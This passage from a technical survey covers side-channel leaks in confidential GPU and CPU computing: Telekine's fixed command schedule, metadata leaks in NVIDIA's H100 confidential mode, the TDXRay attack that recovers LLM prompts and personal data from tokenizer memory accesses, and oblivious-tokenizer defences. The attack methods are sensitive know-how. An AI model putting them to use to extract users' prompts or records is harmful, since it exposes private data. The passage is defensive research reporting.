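1. The application asks to copy the photograph to the GPU. LibTelekine picks a tagged buffer, A, and a tag, t0. It puts a launch of `copy_in` in the launch queue and puts the encrypted, padded photograph in the queue for copies to the GPU. At the next copy slot, the ciphertext travels through the relay to the GPU's staging area. A kernel on the XferStream decrypts it into buffer A and writes t0. Meanwhile `copy_in` has been waiting on the ExecStream. It finds t0 and copies the photograph into the application's memory on the GPU.
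2. The application launches ResNet-50. LibTelekine queues the launch behind `copy_in`, so the network can't start before the photograph is in place. No message to or from the GPU marks the moment when it starts.
3. The application asks for the scores. LibTelekine picks another buffer, B, and another tag, t1, and immediately queues a launch of `copy_out`. Once the network has finished, `copy_out` moves the scores into buffer B and writes t1. At every slot for copies from the GPU, a kernel on the XferStream encrypts whatever is in buffer B, and the relay sends it to the client. When the client finds t1, it gives the scores to the application.

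An example shows the effect on timing. Assume that LibTelekine sends 512 launches every 15 milliseconds and copies 1 megabyte in each direction every 30 milliseconds, as it did in the tests with neural networks. The application makes its three calls at 5 milliseconds. The neural network takes 9 milliseconds to process one photograph and 21 to process the other. These two running times are invented, and the table ignores the delay of the internet connection.

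| Time | What the host observes | Faster photograph | Slower photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ms | 512 launches | `copy_in` starts waiting | `copy_in` starts waiting |
| 30 ms | 512 launches, 1 MB each way | Photograph arrives, network starts | Photograph arrives, network starts |
| 39 ms | Nothing | Network finishes | Network still running |
| 45 ms | 512 launches | Scores are waiting in buffer B | Network still running |
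| 51 ms | Nothing | Scores are waiting in buffer B | Network finishes |
| 60 ms | 512 launches, 1 MB each way | Scores reach the client | Scores reach the client |

The running times for the two photographs differ by a factor of more than two, but the host's column is the same for both. The host can't time the individual layers either, because the launches for all of them would fit into the batch at 15 milliseconds and no interrupts mark when each layer ends.

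If a third photograph needed 35 milliseconds, the network would finish at 65 milliseconds and the client would get the scores at 90. The host would still see the usual transfers at 60 and 90 milliseconds, and would learn something only if the clinic stopped sending as soon as it had the scores.

### How much traffic a schedule needs

A fixed schedule uses its full bandwidth all the time. For the neural-network tests, the arithmetic is as follows:

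```
copies:     2 × 1 MB every 30 ms           = 66.7 MB/s  = 533 Mb/s
launches:   512 × 320 bytes every 15 ms    = 10.9 MB/s  =  87 Mb/s
total:                                                    621 Mb/s
```

Hunt and colleagues list the bandwidth of this schedule as 533 megabits per second, counting only the copies. The launches matter less for their tests with Galois, a system for analysing graphs such as road networks. In those tests, LibTelekine sent 32 launches every 15 milliseconds, which added about 5 megabits per second.

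The launches all travel to the GPU, so the clinic would upload about 354 megabits per second and download about 267. Many office connections can't sustain that upload rate. The traffic would total about 280 gigabytes an hour, even if the clinic processed only one photograph in that time.

The schedule also limits real data to one megabyte every 30 milliseconds in each direction, or about 33 megabytes per second. At that rate, ResNet-50's 97.5 megabytes of weights would take about three seconds to load. Xu and colleagues measured a large language model with 8 billion parameters that needs about 14 gigabytes for its weights. Loading it took about 2 seconds on a local GPU and 152 seconds over a network of 1,000 megabits per second. On Telekine's schedule it would take about seven minutes. The weights can stay on the GPU afterwards, so the user has to load them only once per session.

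Any schedule is secure as long as it doesn't depend on the protected data, so a user can choose a faster or slower one. Hunt and colleagues mention the possibility of 16 launches every 3 milliseconds, with 4 megabytes copied each way every 6 milliseconds. That would need more than 10 gigabits per second, about 20 times as much as the copy schedule they tested. Such bandwidth is realistic only within a data centre.

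The schedule can't depend on what the application is doing. If LibTelekine sent copies faster whenever its queue grew long, the host could learn about the queue's length from the change in pace, and that length may depend on the photograph. The user therefore has to choose a rate in advance, for example by measuring the program with photographs that aren't secret. Commands pile up on the client if the rate is too low, and most of the traffic is padding if it is too high.

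### What the GPU has to provide

Even a perfect schedule on the client doesn't protect the data if an attacker can see when the GPU finishes each kernel. Hunt and colleagues therefore add four main requirements for Telekine's GPU to the private memory, encrypted commands and attestation that a design like Graviton offers.

The GPU must not leak information between tenants. Programs running on a GPU at the same time compete for its caches and memory bandwidth, and each may be able to measure the others' effects. The cautious solution is to let only one tenant use the GPU at a time and to clear the GPU's registers, caches and memory before the next tenant starts.

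It must also conceal kernel completions. Tagged buffers make the usual interrupts unnecessary, but the GPU has to stop sending them.

No-op launches need support from the GPU. LibTelekine could create dummy commands on its own, but only the GPU can decrypt a command, recognise it as a dummy and discard it. The relay can't filter out the dummies because it can't distinguish them from real launches.

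Finally, the GPU must take in commands at a steady rate, so that changes in the encrypted command queue don't reveal how long the kernels take. It should throw away the no-ops and store the real launches internally until it can run them. That storage is limited, so LibTelekine may have to hold back real launches and send no-ops in their place while the GPU catches up.

The GPU must also turn off its performance counters, or at least stop reporting them, because attackers have used them to identify the websites that a GPU was drawing. Unified memory must be disabled too, because it lets software on the CPU move pages of memory to and from the GPU on demand, and that software can then see which pages a kernel uses.

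NVIDIA's H100 meets at least one of these conditions. According to Wang and Oswald, it disables performance counters in confidential mode to prevent side-channel attacks. Hunt and colleagues think their extra requirements are easier to meet than it is to build the basic functions of a GPU TEE. This is plausible, since much of the work could be done in firmware. But only the GPU's maker can make these changes, so the clinic can't get Telekine's guarantees by installing a library and a relay on a GPU it rents today.

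### Limits

Hunt and colleagues say that the schedule can reveal what kind of job is running. They used the same schedule for all the neural networks they trained, so the host couldn't use it to tell which network was running. Their graph programs launched far fewer kernels per interval, so anyone watching the traffic could distinguish the two kinds of work. A user who wants to hide the kind of job can use a generic schedule for everything, but this is slower. It hardly matters to the clinic if the host knows that it runs image recognition.

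Telekine doesn't hide the total running time unless the user asks it to. LibTelekine can keep sending dummies after a job has finished, for as long as the user chooses. The clinic could run every job for a fixed number of intervals, or keep the schedule going all day, which would also hide when patients come in.

Hunt and colleagues argue that total time reveals little about the input, so they let the user decide whether to pad it. Their experiment with ResNet-50 supports this, but the result may not apply to other programs, because ResNet-50 performs the same layers for every photograph. Galois launches a kernel repeatedly until its algorithm reaches an answer, and the number of repetitions can depend on the graph. A language model runs once for each piece of text it produces, so longer answers take more time. For jobs like these, it would be safer to always pad the total time.

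The two streams may also interfere with each other. By design, the XferStream never waits for the ExecStream, but both need the same GPU cores. If the application's kernels occupy the whole GPU, the small kernels that encrypt outgoing data have to wait, and the copy that follows them starts late. The host could then learn something about how long the application's kernels take. Hunt and colleagues never saw this in their tests and think it would be hard to exploit. They expect future GPUs to solve the problem by giving some kernels strict priority or by interrupting others. Until then, the timing guarantee has an exception, because the GPU may respond late even though the client always sends on time.

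Telekine is poorly suited to jobs that use several GPUs. It copies data from one GPU to another by sending it over the user's internet connection to the client and back, even if both GPUs are in the same machine. A direct connection such as NVLink would be much faster, but copies over it would also have to run at a fixed rate, and Hunt and colleagues left this for later work. The NVLink encryption that Asad and Grunseid describe on Blackwell GPUs protects the contents of such copies but doesn't make them run at a fixed rate.

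Hunt and colleagues had to port MXNet and Galois to HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, for the prototype, although they say in their talk that Telekine works without changes to the application. They chose AMD because Telekine splits the GPU's software between two machines, which requires that software's source code, and NVIDIA officially supported only closed-source drivers and runtimes at the time.

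The prototype had no GPU TEE. Hunt and colleagues used ordinary AMD graphics cards and had the relay decrypt the launch commands, to account for the time a real TEE would spend doing so. Because the relay can decrypt commands, it is no longer safe for the host to control it, so the prototype can be used to measure the design's speed but not its security. Their evaluation measures performance and does not repeat the image-guessing attack against Telekine, so the case for its security rests on the reasoning behind the design.

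## What NVIDIA's confidential GPUs still show the host

Telekine needs a GPU with features that nobody sells, but the clinic can rent NVIDIA's GPU-CC. The closest look at what it exposes is the H100 study by Gu and colleagues, presented at MLSys 2026. They found that GPU-CC protects most commands and bulk data moving between the CVM and the GPU but leaves some of the surrounding metadata readable.

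### How the researchers looked

Their server had two AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s. Each test used one GPU because GPU-CC on their machine didn't support more. They ran two CVMs with different versions of Linux, one with NVIDIA's 550 driver and the other with 570.

The researchers controlled the whole machine, so they could observe the traffic from both the confidential virtual machine (CVM) and the host. Inside the CVM, they added logging to the open-source parts of the driver to see what it sent and which keys it used. For control messages, they also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a malicious host could. CUDA's runtime library and part of its driver are closed-source, so they replaced OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA calls, with a modified copy that logged each call.

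They found six paths between the CVM and the GPU, and judged the confidentiality and integrity of each:

| Path | What it carries | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control messages | The driver's requests to the GPU System Processor (GSP), and the replies | Leak: headers and queue positions are readable | Possible weakness: the host can alter queue positions |
| Control transfers | Small blocks of memory that the GSP copies for the driver | Possible leak: large transfers take longer | No problem reported |
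| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | Low risk: the host can see when a report arrives | No problem reported |
| Unified memory | Commands that move pages between CPU and GPU memory | Leak: one set-up channel has a readable queue and completion flags | Possible weakness: the host can alter these, but the commands are signed |
| Memory clearing | Commands to wipe memory that a program has freed | Leak: the commands are signed but not encrypted | Weakness: the host can alter the completion flags |
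| CUDA | The program's data, kernels and launches | Unknown | Unknown |

The protection is uneven because GPU-CC is built on older software designed for a trusted host. Each path has its own format and signalling method, so NVIDIA has to secure each one separately.

### Control messages and transfers

The driver manages the GPU by sending requests to the GSP through a queue in shared memory. It encrypts each request but leaves the header readable, which includes the request's sequence number and how many queue slots it fills. Other readable fields show which messages are waiting. The GSP's replies work the same way.

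To interpret their log, Gu and colleagues used NVIDIA's developer software to decode 1,588 types of request. A host doesn't have the decrypted log, but it can see how many requests the driver makes and when the GPU handles them. If a request fills more than one slot, its length alone identifies its type with high accuracy. So a host could sometimes learn what type of request the clinic's driver made, but not the details.

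The host can also change the queue positions. Gu and colleagues warn that this might make the GPU skip requests, repeat them or process them out of order, which "may partially undermine" the integrity of the job. They don't describe a test in which this worked. If the control channel uses the message counters that Nertney describes in NVIDIA's 2023 white paper, tampering would probably cause an error, and the host can stop the job anyway.

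Control transfers leak information through their timing. Gu and colleagues logged all 4,394 of them during the life of one CVM, 453 from the GPU to the CVM and 3,941 the other way. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the request itself took up most of it. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took distinctly longer, so anyone who can time a transfer can tell whether it was large or small.

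This signal is much coarser than the kernel times in the Telekine experiment. It sorts transfers into two groups, and those transfers carry the driver's own data. Photographs probably travel through the copy engines instead. Gu and colleagues also seem to have measured the times inside the CVM. They say a host could observe the difference by watching the control channel, but they don't report how clear it would be there.

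### Faults, unified memory and clearing

Gu and colleagues studied memory faults by writing a program that caused them. The GSP encrypts each fault report and puts it in shared memory, and the host can read a GPU register that shows the position of the latest report. The host can therefore count the faults but not read the reports. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because faults are rare. That assessment is reasonable for a program like the clinic's, where a fault usually means a bug, but it may not hold for programs that rely on unified memory, which handles page faults during normal operation.

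Unified memory gives the CPU and GPU a single set of addresses and moves pages between them as needed. GPU-CC secures it in two stages. The driver first uses a channel to the Secure Processor (SEC2) to set up 16 pairs of channels, whose queues are in protected GPU memory. It then encrypts its commands and sends them through those pairs, and the GPU encrypts the signals that report progress.

The SEC2 channel's queue and completion flags stay in shared memory without encryption or signatures. A host could try to point the queue at its own commands, but SEC2 checks the signature on every command and should reject them. The commands on this channel are also predefined and contain no secrets. Of the confirmed leaks, this one probably matters least to a customer.

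When a program frees GPU memory, the driver splits the area into chunks and sends SEC2 a signed command to wipe each one. The host can't forge these commands, but it can read them, so it can also see when the clinic's program frees memory and presumably how much.

SEC2 sets a flag after each chunk, and the host can alter the flags because SEC2 can't encrypt them. A false flag might lead the driver to treat memory as clean too early. This shouldn't expose the old data to the host, because the data would still be in the protected region and the GPU wipes everything before returning that memory to the host. But it could matter if two programs in the same CVM distrust each other.

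### What nobody has recovered

Gu and colleagues showed that a host can read certain headers, flags and commands, and they infer that this metadata could reveal how a program behaves. They recovered no photograph, prompt, model weight or answer, and they didn't try to train a model to guess inputs from the metadata, as Hunt and colleagues did with kernel times.

The exposed paths also seem to be busiest when the clinic has the least to hide. According to Gu and colleagues, CUDA interacts with the open-source driver mainly at program startup, when creating channels and fetching keys, and when cleaning up memory. CUDA launches kernels and moves data without it. The total of 4,394 control transfers over a CVM's lifetime is consistent with this.

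Once ResNet-50 is loaded, the control traffic is therefore probably much the same for every photograph. That depends on how the clinic writes its program, though. Here are two ways to handle the memory for cropped photographs:

```
for each photo:
    buffer = allocate(size of crop)
    classify(crop, buffer)
    free(buffer)
```

```
buffer = allocate(1 MB)
for each photo:
    classify(crop, buffer)
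free(buffer)
```

If `free` returns the memory to the driver, the first version produces clearing commands after every photograph, and the amount of memory they clear depends on the crop. The second version produces them only once, at the end, and always for the same amount of memory. Allocating memory in advance is an easy precaution, and Telekine requires it for other reasons.

The CUDA path is a bigger gap than any of the leaks. It carries five kinds of data:

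- the user's data, such as photographs and weights
- the code of the GPU kernels
- the arguments passed to each kernel
- the launch settings, such as the number of threads
- the command queues that tell the GPU what to do next

Almost everything the clinic wants to keep secret travels on this path, and so do the launches whose timing Telekine conceals. Because CUDA's code is closed, Gu and colleagues could only speculate about how it protects this traffic, and they mark its confidentiality and integrity as unknown. Their study therefore doesn't show whether the 2020 timing attack would work on an H100.

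Asad and Grunseid write that confidential computing lets an operator run a workload "without being able to read or alter it". Nothing in the study contradicts this for a customer's own data, but the claim doesn't hold for all the traffic, because the operator can read and alter some of what surrounds that data.

### Remedies and NVIDIA's response

Gu and colleagues recommend that NVIDIA encrypt the metadata of the control queues as well as their contents, and the exposed fields of the SEC2 channel. They also want stronger protection for memory clearing. For control transfers, they suggest making every request take the same time or adding random noise.

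Making every control transfer take the same time is better than adding random delays, because a driver makes thousands of these transfers and an attacker could average the randomness out. Padding a few thousand short requests to the duration of the slowest would probably add little delay overall, since kernel launches and bulk copies don't use this path.

Encrypting the completion flags may be harder. Because SEC2 can't encrypt, NVIDIA might have to send the flags through another part of the GPU or change the hardware.

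Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team before publication. The paper doesn't include a reply from NVIDIA or list any fixes, but it does describe one change in newer drivers. Older drivers signed memory-clearing commands with a key that also had other uses, while newer ones have two keys reserved for clearing. One signs the commands, and the other isn't used yet. Gu and colleagues guess that NVIDIA may later use the second key to encrypt the commands. They don't say whether the change was related to their report.

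Trusted I/O could remove several of the leaks at once, because the queues and flags could move from shared memory to the CVM's private memory, where the host can't read or change them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), an update to the white paper, notes that any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must support it too. Encrypting the link wouldn't change how long a request takes, so the timing difference could remain. Trusted I/O still wasn't ready in the first half of 2026, so customers can't yet rely on it to hide the metadata.

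Gu and colleagues tested only the H100. NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* now also lists confidential computing on Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. Blackwell uses much of the same driver software as the H100, so some of the leaks may well have carried over, but that needs testing.

### NVIDIA's position on side channels

Nertney's white paper sets three goals for the H100: to stop the host from reading code and data, to stop it from altering them, and to withstand basic physical attacks such as a tap on the PCIe link. It lists five kinds of threat that the design covers:

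- software attacks
- basic physical attacks
- rolling software back to an older version
- attacks on the cryptography
- rolling back or replaying data

NVIDIA excludes only sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service from its threat model. It doesn't list side channels as either in scope or out of scope, whereas AMD explicitly excludes them for SEV-SNP.

Most of the white paper's "Side-Channel Attacks" section covers management and debugging access to the GPU rather than side channels. Servers usually contain a small management computer with its own network connection, which technicians use to monitor and repair the machine remotely. It can normally read a GPU's temperature and performance counters and update its firmware. In confidential mode, the H100 blocks any management path that might reach a customer's data and limits the others to general information about the card's health.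 It also disables JTAG, an interface for debugging chips. These are useful protections against administrators, but they don't affect what someone can infer from ordinary traffic, and the section doesn't mention the timing or size of messages.

Performance counters are the only conventional side channel the section covers. They record what the GPU's hardware is doing, so programmers can find out why a program is slow. Nertney accepts that someone could use them to infer how a customer is using the GPU, and says that full confidential mode disables them. A separate developer mode keeps the encryption but leaves the counters available. The attestation report shows when a GPU is in developer mode, so the clinic should reject any GPU in that mode.

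Elsewhere, Nertney says the driver encrypts command buffers, synchronisation signals and error information, and that this "prevents side channel attacks on the user data". Encryption does hide some patterns: because it uses a value that changes with every message, a host can't tell from the ciphertext that the clinic has sent the same photograph twice. But it can't hide when messages are sent, and the Telekine timing model used only this timing.

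The claim also conflicts with Gu and colleagues' finding that some synchronisation signals were still unencrypted under drivers 550 and 570. The white paper came out with an early-access release and warns that such releases may not support everything it describes. Drivers 550 and 570 came after that release, so the product still didn't match at least this part of the description.

GPU-CC also inherits the limits of the CPU technology it relies on. According to *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026), most confidential-computing deployments leave side channels in the processor's internal hardware for application developers to deal with.

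NVIDIA has never publicly promised to hide kernel timing or transfer sizes. If an attacker exploited either, NVIDIA could reasonably say that GPU-CC had worked as designed.

### GPU-CC against Telekine's requirements

Hunt and colleagues list what Telekine needs from a GPU. The list is a good test of GPU-CC because its requirements are meant to remove timing leaks as well as keep data unreadable.

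| Telekine's requirement | What public sources say about GPU-CC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Private GPU memory | A firewall blocks the host from the protected region | Met |
| Attestation | The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings | Met |
| Encrypted, authenticated and numbered commands | Nertney says that command buffers are encrypted and authenticated; Gu and colleagues could not confirm it for kernel launches | Met, according to NVIDIA |
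| No host access to control and status registers | The firewall hides nearly all of them, but at least one readable register changes while a job runs | Not met |
| Unified memory disabled | GPU-CC supports it and encrypts the pages | Not met |
| Performance counters disabled | They are off in full confidential mode and available in developer mode | Met |
| No leaks between tenants running at the same time | With the whole GPU assigned to one CVM, no other tenant runs on it | Met for an unshared GPU |
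| All state cleared between tenants | Nertney says that a reset wipes memory, registers and on-chip storage | Met, according to NVIDIA |
| Kernel completions concealed | Some completion signals are encrypted, but no source says that their timing is hidden | Unknown |
| Dummy launches that the GPU discards | No public description | Unknown |
| Commands taken in at a steady rate | No public description | Unknown |

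The register requirement isn't met, though only one register is known to change, the one that shows the position of the latest memory fault. Others may change too, but NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of the readable registers do.

Telekine disables unified memory so that the host can't watch which pages a program uses. On GPU-CC, the driver that moves the pages runs inside the CVM and encrypts them, so the host can't choose which pages move or read their contents. The host may still detect when pages move, because they pass through a staging buffer. If a program uses different pages for different inputs, that movement could reveal something about the inputs, but Gu and colleagues didn't test this.

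A customer may also be using unified memory without knowing it. Programs often reserve pinned memory, which stays at a fixed place in the computer's memory so that the GPU can fetch data from it quickly. A confidential GPU can't access a CVM's private memory directly. According to Nertney, NVIDIA's software therefore treats pinned memory as unified memory and moves its pages in encrypted form. Deep-learning libraries commonly use pinned memory to load data, so the clinic would have to check its library as well as its own code.

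The three unknowns matter most for the timing attack, because they determine whether the host can tell how long a kernel ran. GPU-CC probably doesn't hide this, because NVIDIA wanted existing CUDA programs to run unchanged, and those programs rely on prompt signals that the GPU has finished. Telekine can do without prompt signals only because its library fetches results on a schedule and checks their tags. On the unified-memory path, the driver watches for encrypted completion signals in shared memory. The host can't read these signals, but it might see the ciphertext change. Gu and colleagues could not see whether kernel launches work the same way.

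The clinic can't add the missing protection by running Telekine unmodified on an H100. Telekine's client shares a key directly with the GPU, whereas GPU-CC negotiates its keys with a driver inside a CVM on the same machine. Telekine also needs the source code of the GPU's software. NVIDIA's kernel driver, closed in 2020, is now open, but the CUDA runtime and the driver component that launches kernels are still closed.

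## Leaks through shared hardware

An attacker can also learn about the clinic's data without watching the link between the CPU and the GPU. Programs on the same machine share hardware, such as the processor's caches, and when one program uses a shared part, that part's speed changes for the others. The attacker of most concern on the CPU is the host, while on the GPU it is often another customer.

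### Recovering prompts from a CVM

Suppose the clinic also rents a large language model (LLM) to summarise doctors' notes. A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's number in a table. The tokenizer usually runs on the CPU, even when the model runs on a GPU.

The entries a tokenizer reads from its vocabulary table can reveal the text it is processing. If a note contains the word "skin", the tokenizer reads the entry for "skin", and an observer who can tell which piece of memory it read can work out the word. Encryption hides the table's contents from the host but not which entries are read, and anyone can download the vocabulary of a popular model.

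Hornetz and colleagues tested whether a malicious host could do this to a CVM protected by Intel TDX. The host controlled the hypervisor but couldn't read the CVM's memory and had no help from inside it. TDX lets a host temporarily block a CVM's access to its own pages, which is useful for moving the CVM to another server. The CVM also shares the processor's caches with the host. Their tool, TDXRay, used the page blocking and the shared caches to record which 64-byte pieces of memory the CVM used. All three Intel server processors they tested were vulnerable.

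The CVM used llama.cpp, a program for running open language models, to run the 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 entirely on the CPU. Finding the Llama table in the CVM's memory took about six hours, but the result stayed valid until the program restarted. The researchers then had each model process 500 questions, once each, and used another language model to tidy the recovered text.

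They scored each recovered question by the number of single-character edits needed to turn it into the original:

```
similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer text
```

If the attacker recovers "Rosewood Ave." as "Rosewood Ave/", one of 13 characters is wrong and the similarity is 92%. So a score in the low nineties can mean the attacker has everything that matters. In a separate test, the researchers used 500 invented personal profiles and counted only exact matches.

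| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Profiles with all credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with the US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

This leak is much more serious than the one in the Telekine experiment, where the attacker could only guess an image's class somewhat better than chance. Here the attacker usually recovered the text almost word for word from a single run. A user would hardly notice the attack, because tokenizing a question during it took 62 milliseconds on average with Llama and 346 with Gemma.

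Hornetz and colleagues point out that a confidential GPU offers no protection against this attack, because the tokenizer processes the text before the GPU receives it. They didn't test a machine with a GPU, but the tokenizer does the same lookups either way. A model with a secret vocabulary would be harder to attack, though most private models are adapted from public ones and keep their vocabulary. The test conditions favoured the attacker because the CVM had a single virtual processor and a fixed clock speed. A busy server that tokenizes many prompts at once might give a noisier record.

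### What the vendors leave to developers

Intel's threat model for TDX does not cover side-channel attacks such as those through the caches, but Intel has made some of them harder, for example by denying the host direct access to a CVM's page tables.

Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. Intel responded in April 2026 that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels. In May, AMD described the techniques as known and outside the threat model of SEV-SNP, and advised developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

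Both responses are consistent with what the companies had promised, but they leave a lot of work to developers. Cryptographers have long written code whose memory accesses don't depend on the key, but most people who write tokenizers have had no reason to write code this way. Few of the programs that customers move into CVMs are data-oblivious. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) notes that attestation doesn't limit what the hardware leaks either.

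The problem extends beyond Intel and tokenizers. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) examined three kinds of privacy software on AMD SEV-SNP and found leaks in all three.

Private information retrieval lets people fetch a database record without revealing which record they want. Some versions hide their memory accesses, but these could still leak on AMD's SEV-SNP, because the host can read the encrypted memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so the host can see whether a write changed anything. Intel's TDX prevents the host from reading the ciphertext. AMD plans a similar protection for its Zen 5 processors, but when the study appeared, KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, didn't support it yet.

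Another program finds the most common entries in many people's private data, such as the websites they visit. It leaked because the steps it ran depended on the data.

The third kind runs code supplied by outsiders on protected data. A malicious function can signal to the host through its memory accesses, creating a covert channel, which is a side channel used deliberately to send data. It carried at least 497 kilobits per second, enough to send the clinic's 600-kilobyte photograph in about ten seconds. A customer who lets outsiders' code run inside a CVM therefore can't rely on the CVM to keep the data confidential.

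The maintainers of all three projects acknowledged the problem and said they were working on stronger protection. According to Zhang and colleagues, the designs from AMD, Intel and Arm all still leak which pages and cache lines a program uses.

### Hiding the tokenizer's lookups

The simplest data-oblivious tokenizer would read the whole table for every lookup and keep only the entry it needs. This would be slow for Llama 3.2, which has 128,256 tokens. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) methods hide which entry a program is looking up while reading far fewer entries.

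Hornetz and colleagues put Llama's table into an existing data-oblivious map. Lookups took 53 to 369 times as long as in an ordinary table, depending on the longest token the map could store. They still took only microseconds per token, so the researchers consider the slowdown acceptable for short prompts, where running the model takes much longer. They timed lookups on a desktop processor, not a complete service in a CVM.

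In *OTRO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result when they tested a complete service on a TDX machine with an H100, using a tokenizer protected by a similar kind of ORAM. Tokenizing took about 19 times as long as without protection. The time to first token, the user's wait for the answer to begin, was 3.1 times as long on average and 5.1 times as long in the worst case.

They then built a faster tokenizer, OTRO, on an older method called square-root ORAM. It works as follows:

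1. The program stores the table in a secret random order and mixes in some dummy entries.
2. For each lookup, it first searches a stash, a short list of entries it has used recently. It always reads the whole stash.
3. If the entry isn't in the stash, the program reads it from the table and adds it. If the entry is already there, the program reads an unused dummy from the table instead.
4. After a fixed number of lookups, it shuffles the table again and empties the stash.

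Suppose that a note contains "the skin on the", and that each word is one token and needs one lookup:

```
word     found in    table position read
the      table       7
skin     table       2
on       table       9
the      stash       4 (dummy)
```

The host sees four reads at four random positions. It can't tell which words they stand for, or that the first word appears twice.

Shuffling the tokenizer's table is the slow part, but Lee and colleagues avoided most of the wait. Because the table never changes, OTRO can keep several copies in different orders and shuffle the used ones in the background while lookups go to the others. It also splits long prompts so that the GPU can process one part while the CPU tokenizes the next.

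For three of the four models tested, the time to first token on 2,000-word prompts was 1.8 to 2.1 times that of an unprotected tokenizer. On 100,000-word prompts, it was 2% to 4% shorter than with the unprotected tokenizer. The comparison slightly favors OTRO, because the unprotected version didn't split its prompts, and splitting would presumably speed it up too. The fourth model, Gemma 3 4B, was still 1.4 to 1.9 times slower on long prompts because the GPU finished too quickly to hide the time spent shuffling. The extra copies took up 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of memory, which is acceptable on a server of this size.

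Lee and colleagues also tried tokenizing on the GPU, where the host can't watch memory accesses. It took 632 times as long as on the CPU, because splitting text into tokens involves many small decisions that a GPU handles badly.

OTRO still reveals the length of the prompt. In a test with a known list of 20,000 prompts, knowing the exact length narrowed the possibilities to the equivalent of about 46 equally likely prompts, or about two for prompts longer than 500 bytes. An attacker rarely has a list that includes the actual prompt, so these figures overstate the usual danger. Rounding lengths up to a few standard sizes would reduce the leak.

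Protecting the tokenizer doesn't protect the rest of LLM inference. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey from May 2026, finds no systematic study of how some of the other parts leak inside TEEs. These include speculative decoding and the stored results that a model reuses from one token to the next.

### Where to run the application

These results strengthen the case for running the application on a client machine, as Telekine does, instead of in a CVM on the host's processor.

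How much this matters depends on what the application does. Resizing a photograph usually means reading every pixel in the same order, so it reveals little. Cropping is riskier because a CVM that reads only the pixels around a lesion may reveal the lesion's location and size through its memory accesses, even if the clinic pads every crop to the same size.

The clinic could also crop the photographs or tokenize the notes on its own computer, then send the encrypted result to the CVM. This needs far less bandwidth than Telekine, because the client doesn't have to send every GPU command. But the CVM would still have to handle the tokens without using their values to look anything up, and the client would have to turn the model's answer back into text.

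Running the whole model in the CVM without a GPU removes the link between CPU and GPU but not the leaks inside the CPU. It is also slower. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, an 8-billion-parameter model took 11.1 seconds to answer a request on a CPU and 0.4 seconds on an NVIDIA H20 in confidential mode.

*Visor: Privacy-Preserving Video Analytics as a Cloud Service* (Poddar, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that analyses video, for example to find and identify objects in a camera's recordings. Unlike Telekine, Visor keeps the application in the cloud and uses data-oblivious versions of its CPU steps. Such programs need both CPUs and GPUs to handle large amounts of video, so Visor uses a TEE that covers both. It also protects the traffic between them against leaks.

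The following simplified example, which doesn't come from Visor, shows what such rewriting involves. Suppose the clinic wants to blank out everything in a photograph except the lesion:

```
for every position in the photo:
    keep = 1 if the position is inside the lesion, otherwise 0
    output[position] = keep × photo[position]
```

The program reads and writes every position in the same order, wherever the lesion is. If it also follows the same path through the code each time it computes `keep`, its memory accesses and instructions are the same for every photograph. But for a lesion of 30 by 30 pixels in a photograph of 224 by 224, this oblivious version handles 50,176 pixels, about 56 times as many as the 900 handled by a version that copies only the lesion.

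Visor's algorithms reduce this kind of waste. They are up to 1,000 times as fast as naive oblivious versions, although Visor still takes 2 to 6 times as long as a system that doesn't hide its accesses. Each step of a program needs its own oblivious algorithm, so a developer who adds a step has to design another one. Poddar and colleagues provide building blocks for common vision tasks and suggest that medical imaging could use the same approach. The clinic could realistically rewrite one cropping step, but probably not a large application that changes often.

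### What another customer on the GPU can learn

Cloud providers often put several customers on one GPU, because a single customer may not keep it busy. By default, programs on an NVIDIA GPU take turns. Server GPUs also offer Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides the card into up to seven partitions, each with its own cores, cache and memory. In three studies from 2026, an attacker with no special privileges shared a GPU with the victim and measured how the victim affected the attacker's own programs.

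Gu, Levine and colleagues found in *Behind Bars* (2026) that MIG partitions on an H100 aren't fully separate. When a program in one partition launches a GPU kernel, the GPU issues memory barriers, which keep memory operations in order. The barriers slightly delay certain reads in the other partitions, so a program there can detect the launches. Different language models launch kernels in different patterns, and a longer answer takes more launches.

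*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studies GPUs on which programs take turns. A turn has a maximum length, but a program with little to do gives up the GPU sooner. A waiting program can measure how long each of the other program's turns lasts, and the sequence of these lengths reveals what kind of work the other program is doing.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) examines NVIDIA's GH200, which combines an Arm CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each area of CPU memory and moves frequently used pages into GPU memory. MIG partitions share both the counters and the driver that moves the pages. When one customer keeps the driver busy, another customer's pages move later.

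The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often an identification is right with the share of cases the attacker finds. A perfect score is 100%.

| Study | Attacker's position | What the attacker inferred | Confidential mode | NVIDIA's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
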